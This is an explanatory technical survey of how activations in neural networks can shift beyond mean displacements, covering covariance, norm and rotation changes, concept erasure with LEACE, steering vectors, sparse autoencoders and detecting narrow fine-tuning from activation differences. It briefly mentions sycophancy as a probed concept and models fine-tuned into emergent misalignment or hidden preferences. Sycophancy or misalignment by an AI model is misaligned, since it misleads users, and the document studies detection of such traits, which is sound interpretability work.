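# Activation shifts that are not mean displacements: changes of variance, covariance, norm and rotation in neural networks

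## Background: five ways a set of activations can change

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. In a language model, the list that one layer produces for one token (a word or a piece of a word) is called an activation. It is a vector of d numbers, where d is the same for every token. An activation shift is a difference between a network's activations in two conditions, such as requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers, or the same prompts before and after further training. Below, A is the baseline condition and B is the shifted one.

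Researchers usually look for a shift by subtracting the average activation in A from the average in B and studying the resulting vector. But the activations' spread in different directions, the way their coordinates rise and fall together, their lengths, and their orientation can all change even if the average hardly does.

### The residual stream and its normalisation layers

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer gives each token a starting vector, the embedding, and sends it through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector, so at any point it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this sum the residual stream in *A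 Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The activations that people compare mostly come from the residual stream at one layer.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, write the update of block ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})),$$

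where h is the stream at one token and F stands for the attention layer and the MLP together. (They use "activation" for a single coordinate of h; here it always means the whole vector.) Norm is a normalisation layer, in most recent models RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt d}.$$

The layer divides the vector by its typical coordinate size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the d coordinates from each of them, then does the same. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows that the division moves every vector onto a sphere of radius √d, and the gain stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid.

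The vectors (4, 1) and (4.4, 1.1) therefore give the next block the same input, since both become (1.37, 0.34) before the gain. Normalization applies only to the copy that the block takes as input. The stream itself is not rescaled, and its length grows with depth, as Xiang (2026) explains in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. McClendon and colleagues conclude that the forward computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its scale.

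Length still has an indirect effect. If a block adds (0, 1) to both vectors, the shorter one turns by 12.5 degrees and the longer one by 11.5, because the addition is smaller relative to the longer vector. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) uses the term "layernorm blindness" to mean that a layer cannot detect how long the stream is and may add too little when it is long. Models also differ in where they normalise. Gemma 2 normalises the output of each layer as well as its input, and OLMo 2 dropped the normalisation of the input, so it helps to check the architecture before interpreting a change of length.

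Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. If the activations rotate but the weights stay fixed, later layers read something different. Although the updates to the stream are additive, the network is not linear in them. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* gives the example of a vector v added at one layer. The later layers all respond to v in non-linear ways, so the change further up is generally neither v nor a simple function of v, which makes the size of a shift a poor guide to its consequences.

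### Mean, covariance, norm and orthogonal maps

Collect n activations from one condition and treat each as a point in d-dimensional space. The result is a cloud, and a few standard quantities describe it. The mean is its centre:

$$\mu = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i .$$

The covariance matrix describes the spread around that centre:

$$\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top .$$

(Software often divides by n − 1, which makes no practical difference for large n.) The entry in row j and column j is the variance of coordinate j, the average squared distance from its mean. The entry in row j and column k is positive if coordinates j and k tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Dividing this entry by the square root of the product of the two variances gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

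The coordinate axes are seldom the most informative directions. The variance along any unit vector u is uᵀΣu. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction v that Σ only scales (Σv = λv), and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. The eigenvectors are the axes of the cloud, and the one with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest spread, which is the first component in principal component analysis (PCA).

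The norm of an activation is its length,

$$\lVert x\rVert = \sqrt{x_1^2+\dots+x_d^2}.$$

How much norms vary depends on the model. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports fairly uniform norms in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, and much larger variation in most layers of Gemma. A few coordinates can dominate the norm. According to McClendon and colleagues, every transformer examined so far has a handful of coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical one, concentrated at a single token position, often the first. An analyst who includes that token in the sample may mostly measure those coordinates.

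An orthogonal map is a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. It preserves lengths and angles between vectors, so it can only rotate or reflect a cloud. It changes the mean from μ to Qμ and the covariance matrix from Σ to QΣQᵀ.

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) takes the activation at the last token of each prompt and models the activations from prompts that show a behaviour and from prompts that do not as two distributions. It first projects the activations onto a few principal components, because estimating distributions in the full space would take too many samples. At d = 4,096, for example, the mean has 4,096 entries, while the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct ones.

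### One small cloud, five changes

The baseline is a set of four activations with two coordinates each, at the corners of a square: (4, 1), (4, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0. The table shows the result of applying each change separately to the baseline, with the points in the same order throughout. Semicolons separate the rows of a matrix.

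| Change | Points afterwards | Mean | Covariance matrix | Average squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | (4, 1), (4, −1), (2, 1), (2, −1) | (3, 0) | [1, 0; 0, 1] | 11 |
| Translation by (0, 2) | (4, 3), (4, 1), (2, 3), (2, 1) | (3, 2) | [1, 0; 0, 1] | 15 |
| Variance of second coordinate from 1 to 4 | (4, 2), (4, −2), (2, 2), (2, −2) | (3, 0) | [1, 0; 0, 4] | 14 |
| Correlation from 0 to 0.8 | (4, 1.4), (4, 0.2), (2, −0.2), (2, −1.4) | (3, 0) | [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] | 11 |
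| Scaling of every vector by 1.1 | (4.4, 1.1), (4.4, −1.1), (2.2, 1.1), (2.2, −1.1) | (3.3, 0) | [1.21, 0; 0, 1.21] | 13.31 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees about the mean | (2, 1), (4, 1), (2, −1), (4, −1) | (3, 0) | [1, 0; 0, 1] | 11 |

Only the translation and the scaling move the mean. The scaling shifts it by (0.3, 0), which an analyst who had only the mean difference could easily mistake for a small translation. The covariance matrix distinguishes the two, because scaling by 1.1 multiplies every variance by 1.21, while translation leaves the variances unchanged. If the cloud had been centred on the origin, the scaling would not have moved the mean.

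Checking the coordinates one at a time misses the change of correlation, because both variances are still 1. The change is visible along the eigenvectors, where the variance has risen from 1 to 1.8 along the diagonal (1, 1) and fallen from 1 to 0.2 along (1, −1). The average squared norm always equals the squared length of the mean plus the sum of the variances. The variances still sum to 2, so the last column does not change either. By the same rule, a wider cloud has longer vectors on average, even without rescaling, as the row with the variance of 4 shows.

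The rotation about the mean leaves every column of the table unchanged. The same four positions are occupied, each by a different item, so detecting the change requires knowing which activation in B corresponds to which in A. More generally, rotating a round cloud, whose covariance matrix is cI for some number c, leaves its covariance unchanged, because Q(cI)Qᵀ = cI for every orthogonal Q. If the cloud is also centred on the origin, rotating it about the origin leaves its mean unchanged too. The square in the table is not centred on the origin, so a quarter turn about the origin would move its mean from (3, 0) to (0, 3).

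Rotating an elongated cloud changes its covariance matrix. A quarter turn changes [1, 0; 0, 4] to [4, 0; 0, 1], which has the same eigenvalues on exchanged axes. The same change would occur without rotation if the first coordinate spread out and the second shrank. Distinguishing the two requires paired data, meaning activations for the same items in both conditions, to which one can fit a rotation.

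A translation also changes the direction of each activation from the origin. The translation in the table turns the activation at (4, 1) by 23 degrees and the one at (2, −1) by 53, so no single rotation could produce both changes. A normalisation layer removes the lengths and leaves only these angles. *The Geometric Price of Discrete Logic* (2026) derives the general rule that RMSNorm turns a translation of the stream into a rotation of each vector on the sphere. The same change can therefore look like a displacement in the stream and a rotation after normalisation, so anyone reporting either should state where they measured it.

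### From a mean difference to a list of features

The mean difference is

$$\delta = \mu_B - \mu_A .$$

Vogels and colleagues call the difference of means the most widely used way to find the direction of a behaviour. The formula does not specify which activations to average, and papers differ. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) pools all tokens of all responses, so a long response counts for more than a short one. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the final answer letter and takes the activation at that letter. These choices determine the sets of activations being compared, and therefore their measured spread and correlation.

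People score how strongly an activation shows the behaviour by taking its dot product with δ, and they steer the model towards the behaviour by adding a multiple of δ to the stream. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detection and steering in *AXBENCH*, on two Gemma 2 models with 500 concepts per test setting, and the mean difference beat sparse autoencoders at both. As *SwordBench* (2026) states, the method assumes that the direction of a concept is the line joining the centres of the two clouds.

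A single vector of 4,096 numbers explains nothing by itself, and this is where the sparse autoencoder (SAE) comes in. An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned stock:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The encoder computes one number per feature, and σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the standard form of this loss:

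$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}\rVert\Big].$$

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Other designs fix the number of active features. For example, the SAE that Morise (2026) trained for *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* has 65,536 features for the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B and keeps the 256 strongest for each activation. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone, and researchers hope that δ can be described by a short list of them.

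The simplest way to match δ to features is to compute its cosine similarity with each decoder column, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The matches are often weak. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compared persona vectors with the features of a crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once, and the best similarities were 0.171 and 0.175, compared with nearly 0.4 in earlier work. A feature with a similarity of 0.175 accounts for 3% of a vector's squared length, and one with a similarity of 0.4 accounts for 16%. Cosine similarity also compares only directions. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) stresses that two features with similar directions don't have to be active on the same tokens, and neither has to influence the other.

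Feeding δ into the encoder works badly. Mayne and colleagues tried it on Gemma 2 2B with a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The vector was so much shorter than a real activation that the encoder's bias term dominated the result. The strongest feature scored 95.04 for this vector and 89.06 for a vector of zeros. Lengthening δ did not help, because the subtraction had removed components that all activations share and that the bias exists to offset. The encoder also cannot output negative numbers, which it would need for the 51.2% of features active on either kind of prompt that were stronger on the prompts without the behaviour.

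Their proposed remedy is to encode the activations of both conditions first and subtract afterwards. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) ranks features by the absolute size of such a difference and keeps the top ones of each sign. The order of operations matters because the encoder is not linear. For example, consider a feature that equals the amount by which the second coordinate exceeds 1, and is zero otherwise. It is zero at every point of the baseline square. When the variance rises to 4, two of the four points reach 2 and the feature's average goes from 0 to 0.5, although δ is exactly zero. Feature averages can thus reflect some changes of spread by accident, but not all. Morise compares how often each feature fires in two datasets and adds up the discrepancies feature by feature. This sum stays at zero if two features start firing together while each fires as often as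 before.

Even when pairs of activations are well matched, their mean difference may mix several concepts. Hiramatsu and colleagues trained a small SAE on the differences between matched pairs and found, for instance, that their mean-difference vector for unsafe responses contained components of refusal.

### What an analyst has to find out

Given activations from two conditions, the first question is whether they differ by more than chance, since even two samples from the same source almost never have identical covariance matrices. If they do differ by more than chance, the second question is what kind of change occurred. The table shows how easily one kind can be mistaken for another: a scaling for a translation, a wider spread for a scaling, or a rotation for an exchange of variances. The third question is which directions changed, since it may be only a handful out of thousands.

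The cause may be a feature that fires more variably, a subgroup of inputs that behaves differently from the rest, or simply longer prompts in one condition. The change may or may not affect what the model does. If every vector grows by 10%, the next normalisation layer divides out the growth, and the output may barely change. But a change in correlation can alter the direction of every activation that later layers read, even if it adds nothing to the average length.

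## Why the means can agree while the conditions differ

Three of the changes to the square (the larger variance, the higher correlation and the rotation about the mean) leave the mean difference δ at exactly zero. The usual classifier for detecting a change between conditions is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum b + wᵀx of an activation's coordinates and predicts from it which condition the activation came from. When the means are equal, training such a probe provably achieves nothing.

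### What equal means rule out

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, wanted to remove a concept such as gender from a network's activations so that no linear classifier could find it. They proved that no linear probe beats the best constant prediction under any convex loss if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. A constant prediction ignores the activation and always gives the same answer, such as the overall share of B. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never larger than the average of the individual predictions' losses. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers.

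The first half of the proof takes one line. Write ℓ(s, z) for the loss of the score s when the true condition is z. Convexity gives, within each condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(b+w^\top x,\,z)\,\big|\,z\big] \;\ge\; \ell(b+w^\top\mu_z,\,z).$$

The probe does no better than it would if every activation equaled its condition's mean. If both conditions have the same mean μ, that substitution gives every activation the score b + wᵀμ, so the prediction is constant.

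For the converse, start from a probe with w = 0 that always outputs the share of B. With two conditions, the gradient of the expected cross-entropy with respect to w is

$$-\pi_A\,\pi_B\,\delta,$$

where π_A and π_B are the shares of the two conditions. If δ is not zero, moving w a little way along δ lowers the loss, so some linear probe beats the constant.

Belrose and colleagues list other equivalent criteria. One that is easy to check on data is that every linear score has the same average in both conditions. Their method, LEACE, is the smallest affine change to the activations that makes the means equal. On biographies encoded by the language model BERT, it reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to chance, while accuracy on the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

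The theorem covers convex losses, but two of the most common measures of a probe's performance, accuracy and AUROC, are not convex losses. AUROC is the probability that a random activation from B gets a higher score than a random one from A, with ties counting half. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a linear score can still rank the classes better than chance when their means are equal. For example, suppose a coordinate takes the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 in B, and −1, −1, −1 and 3 in A. Both means are 0, but the raw coordinate ranks B above A in 9 of the 16 pairs, an AUROC of 0.56, and the rule "B if x is positive" classifies six of the eight points correctly.

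Training would not find that rule, because the best weight under cross-entropy is zero. As He and colleagues note, a probe fitted to the optimum then gives every point the same score, so its AUROC on the fitting data is exactly 0.5. If an analyst equalises the means and a linear probe then scores at chance on the same data, the result was guaranteed and confirms only that the means were equalised correctly. On new data the means will agree only approximately, and a probe may do slightly better than chance for that reason alone.

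Means can also agree overall and differ in every subgroup. He and colleagues studied embeddings of chest radiographs, aiming to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while still allowing diagnosis of a collapsed lung. The two often occur together. Suppose that a tube raises some coordinate by 1 and a collapsed lung lowers it by 2, and that 75% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, against 25% of those without. The average is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 with a tube and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 without one, although the groups differ by 1 among patients with the same diagnosis. In the real data, chest-tube status remained detectable within each diagnosis after LEACE. The same happened with face attributes in all four vision models they tried. It therefore makes sense to compute δ within the obvious subgroups, such as topics or prompt formats, before concluding that the mean did not move.

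### One mean and two spreads

Consider a coordinate that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 in both conditions, with variance 1 in A and variance 4 in B, and suppose that the conditions are equally common. The mean difference is zero, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy predicts 50% for every input. But a value far from zero, in either direction, more probably comes from B. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

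$$\log\frac{p_B(x)}{p_A(x)} = \tfrac38 x^2 - \log 2,$$

which is positive when |x| exceeds √(8 log 2 / 3), or about 1.36. The rule "B if |x| exceeds 1.36" is right for 83% of the activations in A and 50% of those in B, about 66% overall. No other rule based on x does better.

The formula contains x² but no linear term in x, so a quadratic probe, which takes products of coordinates as extra inputs, can represent it exactly. The two conditions differ in the mean of the new coordinate x², which is 1 in one condition and 4 in the other. Similarly, a change in correlation shifts the mean of the product of two coordinates, so a probe that takes this product as an input can detect the change.

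The one-sided rule "B if x exceeds 1.36" is right 58% of the time, so accuracy is again above chance even though no linear probe can improve a convex loss. The AUROC of x is exactly 0.5 here because both distributions are symmetric about the same mean.

The 66% accuracy is for a single coordinate, and it rises when more independent coordinates change in the same way. With ten, the best rule compares the sum of their squares with 18.5 and is right 93% of the time. A change of spread in a few dozen independent directions could separate nearly all inputs of A from those of B while leaving δ at zero.

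### What nonlinear probes find after LEACE

The same thing happens in language models. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) took activations from the middle layer of 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and studied three concepts: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the gender of the person in a biography, and the safety of a response. They also studied 40 facial attributes in image embeddings, each under two evaluation regimes, for a total of 119 settings.

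For each language setting they equalised the class means with LEACE and trained a new nonlinear probe, a small MLP, to recover the concept. Then they went one step further and computed the difference between the covariance matrices of the two classes,

$$\Delta\Sigma = \Sigma_B - \Sigma_A .$$

An eigenvector of ΔΣ with a large positive eigenvalue is a direction in which B varies much more than A, and one with a large negative eigenvalue is a direction in which B varies much less. They kept the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute size, added whatever was left of the mean direction, and deleted all three from every activation:

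$$\tilde x = x - DD^\top x,$$

where the columns of D are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the three directions. The table gives the accuracy of the nonlinear probe, averaged over the 13 models. The first column of figures is the accuracy from always guessing the more common class.

| Concept | Majority guess | After LEACE | After LEACE and deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
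| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

After LEACE, the probe's accuracy still averaged 13 to 22 percentage points above the majority rate. Deleting the extra directions removed nearly all of this advantage for sycophancy, about half for safety and about a quarter for gender. The sycophancy results varied widely between models. In Mistral 7B, the probe's accuracy was 92.0% after LEACE and fell to 55.1%, the majority rate, after the deletion. In the three Qwen2.5 models, it was already at the majority rate after LEACE.

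This is good evidence that concepts affect more than the mean of the activations, and for sycophancy it also narrows down where the remaining information is. It is weaker evidence that the variance itself carries that information. Deleting a direction removes everything along it, including any skew or clustering, so the experiment mainly locates the information. Avitan and colleagues report that deleting more than two eigenvectors did not reduce the probe's accuracy further, so what remained for gender and safety may have a more complicated form than a difference of covariance in a few directions. Their full method removed most of what remained, reducing the probe's accuracy to 53.9% on gender and 51.2% on safety. It follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe in many small steps and moves each activation only along directions in which similar activations naturally vary.

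Accuracy at chance is also weaker evidence than accuracy above chance, because a probe can miss information that is present. For gender in Gemma 3 12B, probe accuracy was at the majority rate after LEACE and rose to 60.6% after the deletion. Deleting directions cannot add information, so the first probe must have missed some. An analyst who gets a null result from one small network trained once should try another before believing it.

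The effect was smaller for images. Averaged over the 40 facial attributes, the probe scored 6.4 points above the majority guess after LEACE and 5.1 after the deletion.

### Equalising the covariance as well

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem from linear probes to polynomial ones, as a first step towards removing differences of covariance too. Again under convex losses, a polynomial probe of degree N cannot beat the best constant if and only if every product of up to N coordinates has the same average in each class. For a quadratic probe, the classes must therefore have the same mean and the same covariance matrix. The eight points used above to illustrate AUROC have variance 3 in both conditions, so a quadratic probe would fail on them as a linear one does. A cubic probe would succeed, because the average of x³ is 6 in A and −6 in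 B.

Quadratic LEACE gives each class its own affine map to a common mean and covariance matrix. It chooses the common mean and covariance that move the data as little as possible on average. In the example with variances 1 and 4, the best common standard deviation is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The method therefore multiplies every value in A by 1.5 and every value in B by 0.75, which gives both a variance of 2.25. Because both distributions were normal, they are now identical, and no probe can tell them apart.

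Real data is not normally distributed, and the method can then do harm by adding information about the label to the data, because each class has its own map. For example, if the original values had been whole numbers, all values of A would now be multiples of 1.5, and an odd multiple of 0.75 could only come from B. Similarly, pixel values lie between fixed limits, so images fill part of a box, and each class's map deforms this box differently. A sufficiently flexible network can learn to recognise the deformations.

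Quirke and Belrose observed this in image classifiers. They trained networks on three image datasets and measured how hard the classes were to learn by the area under the curve of validation loss against the amount of training data. Plain LEACE made learning harder across all architectures. The quadratic version generally made it harder still for simple feedforward networks, but with two more sophisticated architectures, ConvNeXt and Swin, the loss stayed high for about 16 passes through the data, then fell abruptly and ended lower than on unedited images. On normalised images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the area under the curve for ConvNeXt was 5.09 without editing, 5.20 after LEACE and 1.67 after quadratic LEACE. Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring" and advise caution with quadratic erasure generally.

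They also tried a variant that applies one projection to all classes and deletes the directions in which some class's covariance is furthest from the average. Because the projection is the same for every class, it cannot add information about the label, but it leaves some of the difference in covariance between classes. Surprisingly, this variant often made the classes easier to learn than LEACE alone did. They suspected that the deletion works like data augmentation, but a follow-up test was ambiguous.

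Suppose an analyst equalises the mean and covariance of conditions A and B by applying a different map to each, and a flexible probe still separates them. The conditions may differ in some higher-order way, or the maps themselves may have created the difference. Using a single map for both conditions avoids the second possibility, but it leaves the mean and covariance incompletely matched.

### Where the mean difference works

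It is still reasonable to compute δ first. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared language models before and after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow subject, and tried to identify the subject without seeing the training data.

The activation difference lens runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, it subtracts the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens and averages over the samples, which gives one vector per position. Each vector is the mean difference for A = before and B = after. It can be read by inserting it into a running model to see which tokens become likely, or by steering the fine-tuned model with it to see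 what the model writes about. Fine-tuning on number sequences had given one model a preference for cats, and its vector produced the tokens "cat", "kitty" and "tiger".

To measure this, they gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to describe the fine-tuning objective. A second language model that knew the true objective graded the description from 1 to 5. The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their training had involved false facts, bad advice that leads to wider misbehaviour, the fondness for cats, or a game of hiding a word.

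| Agent | Broad objective correct (grade 2 or more) | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| With the lens, up to 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Averaging over irrelevant text was far more informative than asking the models 50 questions. The signal survived even when they used the original model from before its chat training, which made the total change between A and B much larger.

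Minder and colleagues think the vector δ is a form of overfitting. The training documents all share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. They tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's component. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. Predictions on ordinary text got better in two, as one would expect if δ were a constant bias that helps only on the narrow subject. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much that swapping in the original component along almost any direction made its predictions worse.

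The same explanation predicts when the method should fail, and the evidence fits. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal numbers of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The signal was also weaker after training on fewer documents, and generally weaker at later tokens in the text. Broad chat training left few traces or none.

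Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace in Llama 3.2 1B, but it also made the model absorb the false facts less well, so weaker learning could explain the weaker trace. For the Qwen and Gemma models this loss was considerably smaller, yet their traces also faded. A model can therefore acquire most of what the training was meant to teach while its average activation on unrelated text carries little trace of it. This does not show that the change has moved into the covariance, because the new knowledge may become active only on text about the subject. In that case, the remedy is to collect activations on such text. Either way, a small δ on general text is poor evidence that training changed little.

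### When individual differences disagree

The lens works because fine-tuning pushes almost every activation in a similar direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined what happens when the directions differ. He used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, he computed δ from 250 pairs of activations, one at an answer that shows the behaviour and one at an answer that does not. He then steered the model with δ on 500 other questions and measured whether this made answers showing the behaviour more likely.

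On average, the vector pushed the model in the intended direction, but on about a third of the questions it pushed the model the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would steer badly. The first was how closely the individual differences agreed in direction with their average, which was used as the vector. In the datasets that steered worst, many differences were nearly perpendicular to it. The second was how much the two sets of activations overlapped along the line joining their means.

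The rule for average squared norms, which held for the points of the square, also shows what the first property measures. With Δᵢ for the difference between item i's two activations, it reads

$$\frac1n\sum_i\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_\Delta,$$

where Σ_Δ is the covariance matrix of the differences and tr adds up its diagonal. If half of the items move by (1, 3) and the other half by (1, −3), the mean difference is (1, 0). Its squared length is 1, while the average squared length of the individual moves is 10. Each item's move has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the average. Collecting more data does not help: the estimate of δ becomes more precise, but it represents each item as badly as before. In Braun's data, 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets, including many that steered unreliably.

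Although activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped along the line joining their means, linear classifiers found other directions along which the two sets barely overlapped, even in datasets that steered badly. One of these classifiers, linear discriminant analysis, uses the direction Σ_W⁻¹δ, where Σ_W is the average covariance matrix within the two sets. This gives less weight than δ does to directions in which the activations vary a lot. So the covariance matters for choosing a direction even when the means differ.

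Braun concludes that many behaviours have no single linear direction that represents them well. His evidence is correlational and comes from one model, and one of his experiments complicates the account. He built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which included an explicit instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. The instructions made the differences from individual pairs agree much better, and in some cases ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as the full set. Yet these vectors steered no more reliably than the others. Good agreement in the training pairs may therefore reflect the shared instruction more than the behaviour, so an analyst should measure agreement on prompts like those of interest.

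Disagreement among the differences can also change the spread of B. Since each activation in B is its counterpart in A plus Δᵢ,

$$\Sigma_B = \Sigma_A + \Sigma_\Delta + C + C^\top,$$

where C is the table of covariances between the coordinates of the activations in A and those of their differences. If the moves are unrelated to where the items started, C is zero and all disagreement appears as extra variance. The moves (1, 3) and (1, −3) would add 9 to the variance of the second coordinate. But C need not be zero. In the quarter turn of the square about its mean, the four points move by (−2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) and (2, 0). Every point moves by 2, but the moves sum to zero and the terms in C cancel Σ_Δ exactly, which is why that rotation left no trace in either the mean or the covariance matrix.

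## Testing whether spread or correlation changed

When the square's variance or correlation changes, its covariance matrix changes too. To find such a change in real activations, an analyst estimates the covariance matrix in each condition and compares the estimates. They will always differ somewhat because each comes from a limited sample, so a statistical test has to account for sampling error. They will also differ if the prompts in one condition are longer or cover other topics, but careful data collection can rule out this explanation.

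### Collecting comparable activations

The best design runs the same prompts in both conditions, so that topic, length and difficulty affect both equally. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows how much this pairing can help. It measured how far a first training step on insecure code, or on the same code with a harmless framing, would push a model towards misaligned answers. The readings for the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99 across prompts. The standardised difference between the datasets was 0.08 when the readings were treated as two independent samples, and 0.50 when each prompt was compared with itself. Pairing is impossible when the prompts define the conditions, as with refused and answered requests. The analyst then has to match the prompts for length, topic and format as closely as possible.

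Activations should also come from the same token position. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) recorded two language models on ordinary text and found that the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe them, rose steadily with position. The correlation between an activation and earlier ones also depended on position. Both measures stayed nearly flat in an artificial signal with constant statistics. Neither measure is a covariance matrix, but a cloud of activations that needs more dimensions has a different shape, so comparing token 20 in condition A with token 200 in condition B would probably show a difference unrelated to the conditions. Positions easily become mismatched when one condition adds an instruction at the start of the prompt, which moves every later token. Adding an irrelevant instruction with the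 same number of tokens to the other condition keeps the positions equal.

The independent unit should be the prompt. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of an activation's variance, so a thousand tokens from ten prompts contain far less information than a thousand separate prompts. Repeated generations from one prompt cause the same problem. One experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* had 5,200 generations but only 8 distinct prompts. Treating those generations as independent would leave the estimate unchanged but make its standard error about 25 times too small. The paper therefore computes its statistics within each prompt first and then across prompts. The exception is one group of results reported on 195 rows from 75 prompts, for which the paper acknowledges that the proper intervals would be wider.

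The simplest way to get one activation per prompt is to use the last token's activation. Averaging over all tokens also gives one vector per prompt, but it discards the spread within prompts, which may be what changed.

The two samples should have the same size because smaller samples make the variance look more uneven across directions. For activations with 50 dimensions and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix is about 1.5 with 1,000 activations and about 2.9 with 100. An analyst comparing these two samples could easily conclude, wrongly, that the variance had increased along some direction in the smaller one.

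### Massive activations

Transformers tend to have a few huge coordinates at the first token, known as massive activations, which can dominate a covariance matrix. In the middle layers of ten language models, Delisle and Tan (2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*) found that up to 99.9% of the variance lies along the first principal component. The table shows the effect, in five of the models, of leaving out the first token of each text and then also the special tokens that the tokenizer adds. The texts were at most 128 tokens long.

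| Model | All tokens | Without first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token is enough for GPT-2 and Llama but does almost nothing for Pythia and Qwen, which also have massive activations at other positions. In Llama, it works only if the text begins with the usual start marker. Without the marker, the first component still accounted for 91% of the variance after the first token was dropped.

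A difference in prompt length alone can look like a change of spread. Suppose that the first token of every prompt has the value M in some coordinate, where all other tokens are near zero. If the first token is a fraction p of all tokens, the variance of that coordinate is p(1 − p)M². This is 0.0196M² for prompts of 50 tokens and 0.0099M² for prompts of 100, so the variance roughly halves although the model processes every token as before. In a small Pythia model, Delisle and Tan found that the first component's share fell from 88% to 67% to 33% as they lengthened the text chunks from 128 to 512 to 2,049 tokens.

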